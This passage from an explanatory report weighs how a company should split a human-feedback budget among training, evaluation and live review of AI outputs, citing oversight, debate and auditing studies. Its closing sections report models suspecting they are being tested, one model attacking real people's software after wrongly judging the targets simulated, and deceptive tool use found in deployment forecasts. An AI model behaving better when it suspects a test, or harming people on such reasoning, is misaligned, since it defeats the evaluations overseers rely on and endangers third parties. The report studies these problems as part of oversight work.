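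Review also loses its funding only because the budget is fixed. Even with a million answers, review would prevent $4.84 of harm per dollar. If the company could keep spending until the next dollar prevented only a dollar of harm, it would spend about $336,000, including $200,000 on review. A manager whose best plan leaves out review should therefore ask for a larger budget before dismissing the reviewers.

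### Rare catastrophes, missed errors and a wrong learning curve

Suppose five answers in a million cut off a customer's emergency calls, and each does $200,000 of harm. Such answers are too rare for ordinary training labels to prevent. If half of them are among the 50,000 flagged answers, they raise the value of review from $4.84 to $6.84 per dollar spent, which is still less than the $10.66 from training.

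The result changes if the company knows which answers are most likely to be dangerous. Suppose a search for words such as "alarm" finds 500 answers, including four of the five dangerous ones. Engineers can review these for $25.37 per answer, or about $12,700 in total. If they catch 80 per cent of the dangerous answers they read, the review prevents $640,000 of harm on average, or about $50 of harm per dollar spent, so it should come before everything else. A random evaluation sample of 1,200 answers would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of the five.

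A lower catch rate reduces the value of review, but with 100,000 answers the company should still review every flagged answer as long as reviewers catch more than about 36 per cent of the errors. Below about 18 per cent, it should stop reviewing altogether. Some reviewers do worse than that, like the testers in Anthropic's coding study. A company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore can't be sure that it should spend half of its budget, or any of it, on review.

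The learning curve is the least certain part of the model, but getting its shape wrong matters little. Suppose the company fits the curve correctly at 2,000 labels, but beyond that point the reducible part of the error falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of n instead of the square root. The best plan would move only about $530 from training to evaluation, and keeping the old plan would cost the company less than $150.

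The plan does much worse if training stops reducing the error rate after 3,000 labels, because it then wastes $11,700. In that case, the company should buy about 300 more evaluation questions and keep the other $10,500, because spending it would prevent less than a dollar of harm per dollar spent.

An evaluation that is large enough to choose between two versions can still be far too small to show whether training has reached a plateau. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 labels should lower the error rate by 0.53 percentage points, but a comparison on 568 questions has a standard error of 0.94 points. Detecting the fall reliably would take at least 7,000 questions, or $28,000, though adding an autorater could reduce that cost.

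### Studies that divide a budget between uses

Most research that considers more than one use of human feedback covers only two. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye and colleagues split labels between training a predictor and correcting the average of its predictions. They tested their formula for the split on 10,000 human ratings of wine, and it gave a training share of 10.3 per cent. Of the shares they tried, 10 per cent worked best, and anything from 5 to 20 per cent did about as well. Using every rating for training gave by far the worst estimates, with typical errors 2.2 to 3.2 times those of a plain average of the human ratings.

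The formula requires a learning curve, which Ye and colleagues fitted to a separate set of 10,000 reviews that they did not count in the budget. A company would have to pay for those reviews too. They also tried fitting the curve to single training runs at a few small sizes. This made the recommended splits vary more, but the estimates were only slightly less precise because many splits are nearly as good as the best one.

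*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) reports a case in which training reduced the need for live review. AI models answered questions about medical images, and answers with confidence scores above a threshold could skip review. Labels could be used to improve the score or to certify the threshold, which means showing with 95 per cent confidence that at most 20 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. With 1,000 labels and one threshold for five AI models, 6.8 per cent of answers could skip review when every label was used for certification, compared with 37.6 per cent when half of the labels were used to retrain the score.

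For one of the models, however, the best choice was to use all 500 labels for certification. This let 48.7 per cent of its answers skip review, compared with 5.1 per cent when half of the labels went to retraining. The model's original confidence score was already good, and retraining left only 250 labels for certification. A company should therefore check how well its existing confidence score works before using labels to improve it. The limit of 20 per cent wrong answers is very loose. With a limit of 5 per cent, neither approach could certify a threshold for the five models together.

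Tax audits are the closest real example of all three uses. The US Internal Revenue Service audits suspicious tax returns to recover money, which resembles live review. It also audits about 15,000 random returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the model that picks suspicious returns. It excludes the audits of suspicious returns from both the estimate and the training data.

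Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both maximize reward and produce population estimates. They simulated choosing 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000, using real audit records from 2006 to 2014. The last column of the table gives the typical error, which combines bias and spread.

| How the simulation chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Typical error |
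|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, with about 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 9.7% |
| Known chances, higher for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 14.8% |

Henderson and colleagues favour the method in the third row because public bodies often need estimates without systematic bias. But its estimates vary a lot, so any single one could be badly wrong. A company that wants a good estimate this year might prefer the second row, where a small random sample cost about 5 per cent of the recovered tax and nearly halved the typical error. That estimate is only as reliable as the model used to predict results for the unaudited returns.

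### Using a judgement more than once

A reviewer who corrects an answer also produces a training label. Lykouris and Weng note that Meta uses its content reviewers' decisions to train its AI.

In the illustrative model, counting these labels can make live review almost as good a use of money as training labels, even with heavy traffic. With a million answers, a $4 review directly prevents about $19 of harm. If it also teaches the AI as much as a $2 training label does, it prevents another $21, for a total of about $10.20 per dollar spent. Buying training labels prevents $10.66 per dollar. A company with heavy traffic should therefore find out how useful its reviews are as training data before it stops paying for them.

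Reviewers see an unrepresentative sample of answers. In the model with 100,000 answers, 28 per cent of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 2.8 per cent of all answers. Anyone who treated the review records as a random sample would overestimate the error rate tenfold. An autorater trained on those records without correction would also predict far too many errors.

Reviews of flagged answers also don't reveal the errors the software failed to flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem in research that uses AI to label job postings, where a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. The paper recommends checking both the postings the AI labelled and those it didn't, and concentrating the checks where misses are likely.

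The company can do this by adding a random audit of unflagged answers. Suppose it reviews all 5,000 flagged answers anyway and pays $2,000 for judgements of 500 of the 95,000 others. If each audited answer counts as 190 unflagged answers, the estimated error rate has a standard error of 0.51 percentage points. A purely random sample would need about 1,040 judgements to be as precise, so reusing the reviews saves the company more than half the cost. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, the estimate will be a fifth too low, and the company has to divide it by the share of errors they catch to correct it.

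*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses a random audit to keep adjusting the confidence threshold for human review. A person checks every case that scores below the threshold and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. The aim is to let no more than a chosen share of the AI's errors go unchecked. Suppose this share is 10 per cent, the spot-check probability is 5 per cent and the step size is 0.01. Each error found by a spot check then raises the threshold by 0.17, because it stands for about 20 similar cases. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

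The method works even if the confidence score is poor. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of unchecked errors will differ from the target by at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check probability) / expected number of errors

With 2,770 errors, the limit is 120/2,770, or 4.3 percentage points. If the company updates the threshold only after every batch of 100 answers, the limit becomes 76 points, which is too loose to be useful, so the company should update more often. The proof also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, 28 per cent of all errors will reach customers instead of 10 per cent. The number of checks also varies with the AI's performance, so a company with a fixed budget can't guarantee meeting the target.

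Reusing evaluation questions for training causes a different problem. If the company trains the AI on 568 questions with corrected answers, the next version may get them right because it has memorised them, so its score on them no longer measures how well it will handle new questions. Scores can also mislead when the company reuses questions only to choose between versions. If it compares 20 equally good versions on the same 568 questions, the top scorer will seem about 1.3 percentage points better than it really is, by luck alone. The company needs fresh questions to measure that version's performance.

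Cross-validation partly avoids the trade-off between training and evaluation by using every labelled question for both. The company divides its questions into five groups and trains five versions, each on four groups, then tests each version on the group it didn't see. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) found that repeating the division 20 times was worth as much as making a single test set 2.2 to 10.5 times larger, with the smallest gains when there were only 5 to 10 labels. But cross-validation measures how well the training method works on average, rather than testing the version customers get, which is usually a further one trained on all the data. The groups also have to be separate, because the result will look too good if the same customer's question appears in two of them in slightly different words.

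### Spending the budget in rounds

The company doesn't know its error rate, catch rate or learning curve when the year begins, so it shouldn't commit the whole $40,000 at once. It should first pay for any review that it considers essential, such as the answers about emergency calls. It can then spend about a tenth of the budget on a pilot:

| Purchase | Cost | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 800 training labels | $1,600 | With the next purchase, how quickly training helps |
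| Judgements of two versions, trained on 200 and 800 labels, on 500 random questions | $2,000 | The error rate, and the share of errors that the software flags |
| Reviews of 100 drafts known to be wrong | $400 | The catch rate, to within about 8 points |

The two versions should differ by about 3.5 percentage points, which is large enough to detect with 500 questions. The pilot uses small numbers of labels because the curve is steep there and the difference is easier to detect, so it can't show where the curve levels off. The estimate of how many errors the software flags will also be rough, because the better version will make only about 28 errors on the 500 questions.

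These costs belong in the budget. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for choosing which wildlife recordings and images to label, found that studies almost never counted the labels they used for testing. It recommends budgeting separately for training and evaluation and reporting the split. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) counts its pilot labels against the budget and attributes some failures of adaptive methods to reusing those labels in the final estimate. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) uses one set of labels to build panels of autoraters, another to choose between panels, and a third to test the chosen panel. The network company should likewise set aside some questions that nobody uses for training or for choosing a version.

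After the pilot, the company might reserve $6,000 for surprises, such as a new router that the AI handles badly. It can spend the other $30,000 in four rounds of $7,500. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) describes buying training data in rounds. The buyer estimates how many more examples it needs to reach a target, buys them, trains again and revises the estimate. Each round takes time and money to set up, so the number of rounds is limited. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) adds a penalty for missing the target, which gives the buyer a reason not to buy too few examples.

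Training should get more of the money in the early rounds. Once half of the year's answers have been sent, a new label can improve only half as many, so the value of the next dollar spent on training falls from $1.80 to 90 cents, while a review is worth as much on the last day as on the first. If the company will keep using the AI or the labels next year, it should count those later answers too.

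After each round, the company recalculates what the next purchase would be worth. For review, it multiplies the share of borderline drafts that reviewers correctly fix by the harm of an error, then divides by the price of a review. For training, it uses the updated learning curve. At 8,860 labels, another 1,000 would cost $2,000, lower the error rate by 0.055 percentage points and prevent about $3,300 of harm, or $1.66 per dollar. For evaluation, another 100 questions would cost $400 and be worth about $650, or $1.61 per dollar. Because these returns are so close, moving money between training and evaluation would gain almost nothing.

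A sensible rule is to move money only when one use seems at least twice as valuable as another, and to move no more than a quarter of the next round's budget. Because the estimates are noisy, a company that reacts to every change will keep hiring and dismissing reviewers for no reason. The company should act faster if the catch rate collapses or a dangerous kind of error appears.

Some signs of a bad split are visible without any calculation:

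| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Reviewers change almost none of the borderline drafts | Too much review, or a low catch rate |
| Reviewers correct the same mistake every week | Too little training on that topic |
| New labels no longer improve results on fresh questions | Too much training, or poor labels |
| Nobody knows whether the latest version is better than the last | Too little evaluation |
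| Evaluation results never change a decision | Too much evaluation |
| Traffic has doubled but the split is the same as last year | Nobody has recalculated it |

The company should check the cause before moving money, for instance by using test drafts when reviewers change almost nothing.

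## Adjusting the split when experts can barely judge the work

In the examples so far, an engineer has needed about 12 minutes to judge an answer. Suppose the network company's AI now designs whole office networks. Some faults appear only when two sites lose power together, and an engineer needs 20 hours per design to rule them out. The equal-marginal-value rule still holds, but each judgement now takes about 100 times as long, which changes the case for each use.

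### Oversight as a question of price

Scalable oversight means assessing AI systems' work even when the systems know more than the people checking it. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the obstacle will usually be the time that assessment takes. People could assess almost any single action if they spent long enough on it, but AI systems take far too many actions for that. People discussing scalable oversight often imagine instead actions that no one could ever understand. A reply under the essay adds that the reviewer needs to know only how good the AI's solution is, not what the best solution would be.

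If the company's AI produces 2,000 designs a year, checking each for 20 hours would cost about $5.1 million at $127 an hour. A budget of $100,000 allows $50 per design, or about 24 minutes. Shlegeris argues that this budget per action determines how subtle a fault people can find, and that a good oversight method finds subtler faults for the same money.

Shlegeris accepts that checking some actions could cost more than the whole project, in which case it hardly matters whether people can't understand the actions or can't afford to check them. Shlegeris considers this unlikely for early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people, but the essay offers no experiment to support that forecast.

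The company could instead spend its $100,000 on full investigations of 39 randomly chosen designs. If reviewers spend 24 minutes on every design, they miss every fault that takes longer to find and can't tell how many there are. If 4 of the 39 designs have such faults, the company knows that it has a serious problem, even though it has repaired only those four.

### Too few judgements, or judgements that come too late

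Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, where the budget buys too few judgements, from high latency, where each judgement takes too long. Hiring helps with throughput, since ten engineers can investigate ten times as many designs as one, but each customer still waits at least 20 working hours unless several engineers can share one investigation.

In live review, the customer or the AI has to wait, so if waiting costs $15 an hour, a 20-hour review adds $300. Delay also makes training less effective when developers update the AI continuously, because last week's labels describe work that the current version might not produce. An evaluation for next month's release can usually wait. Slow, thorough judgements therefore suit evaluation and occasional rounds of training better than live review, unless the company can safely hold the work back.

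### Whether better models need fewer, dearer labels

Shlegeris suggests that if more capable models learn more from each example, the best plan may be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the company has $50,000, and a quick label costs $25 and a thorough one $500. Quick labels miss subtle faults, which adds 6 percentage points to the trained model's error rate, while thorough labels add 1 point. Training on only n labels adds a further 1/√n to the error rate of an ordinary model, and half that for a model that needs a quarter as many labels.

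| Error rate after training | 2,000 quick labels | 100 thorough labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Model that needs a quarter as many labels | 7.1% | 6.0% |

The better learner gains little from the extra quick labels because it soon learns everything they can teach, including their mistakes.

Mallen and Belrose found some evidence for this when they trained models of different sizes on a yes-or-no version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Between 256 and 1,024 good labels drew out most of what a model with 70 billion parameters knew, but not reliably for one with 8 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with about ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. So as models improve, good labels alone seem to become the best purchase at smaller budgets. If ten labels were enough for the network designs, $10,000 would pay for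 nearly eight hours of an engineer's time on each label.

Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak. GPT-4o-mini may have done well because of its earlier training or the way OpenAI's service works. The tasks also drew mostly on knowledge the models already had, unlike questions about the company's own products. Shlegeris's conjecture concerns reinforcement learning, which the experiment didn't use.

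Two results from 2026 described earlier fit the conjecture. Aouad and colleagues found that the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly, which supports buying fewer of them. The other study found that wrong answer keys harm reinforcement learning, which supports checking each key. Neither study tested the conjecture by comparing cheap labels with expensive ones at the same total cost. The company can test it by training on 10, 30 and 100 thorough labels and stopping when the results level off.

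Faster learning doesn't reduce the number of judgements evaluation needs. Estimating a 10 per cent error rate with a standard error of 2.5 points takes 144 judgements, which cost about $4,900 at $33.83 each and $72,000 at $500 each. When work becomes harder to judge and models learn faster, evaluation may therefore need a larger share of the budget and training a smaller one.

### How much AI help improves human judgement

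An autorater that is no more accurate than the AI it judges can at most halve the number of human labels needed, so it can't replace the engineers. It may still help them work faster or notice more.

The clearest measurement of both comes from a legal task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt cases against seven legal requirements. Half of the case reviews came with an AI's recommendations, each linked to quotations from the court files. Students were right about 94 per cent of the time with the AI's help and about 88 per cent without it. With help, they also took 26 per cent less time per requirement, roughly 37 seconds instead of 49.

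The AI's help was most useful where students had to search many pages for a fact. On one such requirement, whether the evidence supported the claimed debt, assisted students made 62 per cent fewer errors. They sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The AI alone was right about 93 per cent of the time, so most of the improvement came from following it. A court may still want a person to make the decision, but a company that cares only about accuracy should consider whether the last percentage point justifies human review.

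In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied the harder cases that an AI would escalate to people. Crowd workers and an AI checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5 per cent of the 280 where it was least confident. The majority vote of unassisted workers was right on 71.3 per cent of those 280, and sending them to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

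The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI checker's output. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI's verdict was right, and did not measurably reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those with no assistance when it was wrong.

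With evidence-only help and majority votes, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. Some of the assisted workers had done the task before, so practice may account for part of that gain. In a later round, unassisted workers' accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent across all the sentences. Evidence no longer helped workers on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The network company's engineers are also practised, so the company should repeat its own test every few months. Assisted workers took about four minutes per rating in the experiment that reached 91.3 per cent, but Jain and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of assistance on speed.

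*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of reports about illegal online content, also found a trade-off between speed and resistance to AI errors. People decided faster with a conventional AI explanation when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply with that explanation but less with "evaluative" help, which sets out evidence for and against the options.

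Debate takes that idea further by having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Reading a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, did not improve it. The accuracy of weighted votes from panels of judges rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but a panel requires paying several people for each item. Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong more than four times in ten, which is too often for a decision about a hospital's network.

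Debate can also fail when the judges are biased. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers planted biases in short mystery stories. Judges' accuracy ranged from 29 per cent on one story to 72 per cent on another. Judges who said they relied on physical evidence still sided with the planted bias 69 per cent of the time. Asking engineers to explain their decisions therefore may not show whether a persuasive AI has misled them.

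### What halving the review time changes

Suppose AI help cuts the price of a live review in the earlier model of the home-customer AI from $4 to $2, and reviewers still catch 80 per cent of the errors they see. The budget is still $40,000, and the prices of training labels and evaluation questions don't change.

| Answers a year | Price of a review | Training | Evaluation | Review | Harm prevented by the next dollar |
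|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $4 | $17,730 | $2,270 | $20,000 | $1.80 |
| 100,000 | $2 | $26,480 | $3,520 | $10,000 | $0.98 |
| 300,000 | $4 | $24,100 | $3,200 | $12,700 | $5.20 |
| 300,000 | $2 | $10,300 | $1,100 | $28,600 | $12.60 |
| 1,000,000 | $4 or $2 | $35,300 | $4,700 | $0 | $10.66 |

With 100,000 answers, reviewers were already reading everything the software flagged, so the company spends the savings from cheaper reviews on training and evaluation. With 300,000 answers, most flagged answers had gone unread. Cheaper reviews now prevent more harm per dollar than training does, so the company more than doubles its spending on review. With a million answers, the first dollar spent on review would prevent $9.68 of harm instead of $4.84, which is still less than it would prevent if spent on training.

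These gains depend on the catch rate. With 100,000 answers, halving the price reduces the remaining harm by about $13,000, but that benefit disappears if reviewers trust the AI's help too much and their catch rate drops from 80 to 70 per cent. The company should therefore test assisted reviewers on drafts with known errors, including errors the assistant misses, before it moves any money. The saving may also be smaller than half. Worledge and colleagues measured a 26 per cent saving, which would lower the price only to about $3.

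### When the AI suspects a test

Evaluation is less useful if an AI behaves better in tests than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

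A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic's audit looked for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43 per cent of transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

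*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier model that had tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such failures as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

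Suppose an AI takes a harmful shortcut in 1 per cent of cases when it believes the work is real and in 0.1 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of staged cases and 5 per cent of real ones, the rate of harmful shortcuts will be 0.14 per cent in staged tests and 0.96 per cent in real use. Running more staged tests would make the company more confident in the wrong figure. A random sample of about 140 real cases would have a standard error about equal to the staged tests' bias, so any larger random sample of real cases would give a better estimate than unlimited staged tests.

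This favours moving judgements from staged tests to real use when the AI behaves differently if it suspects a test, real work looks less like a test, and the failure is common enough to appear in a sample the budget can cover. If suspicion makes no difference, staged tests are often a better use of the budget. Their designers can concentrate on dangerous situations and usually know the right answer in advance, whereas an engineer may need hours to judge a real network design.

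### Sampling real use before release

A company can sample real use without exposing customers to a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and almost all of those from traditional tests.

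In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release. In 13 comparable cases where the rate of a bad behaviour changed by at least half, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming no change. The worst forecast put the rate of one deceptive use of the browser tool at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the replay differed from the real system, for example in how tools responded.

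AI graders, not people, labelled all of these replies. A company using the method still needs engineers to judge a random part of the sample and use those judgments to correct the graders' average. It also has to protect customers' privacy. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it, with identifying details removed.

Random samples are unlikely to include rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and paying engineers $33.83 per message to judge that many would cost $6.8 million. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. The company therefore needs its separate budget for severe failures, even if the AI recognises many of the tests.

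Past conversations also can't include requests that customers will make only once the AI can do more. If the new version is the first that can change a firewall by itself, last month's questions won't show how it uses that ability. Subtle faults are also no easier to see in real cases. An engineer who spends 24 minutes on a design will miss faults that take 20 hours to find, whether the design came from a test or a customer, so part of the random sample should get the full investigation.
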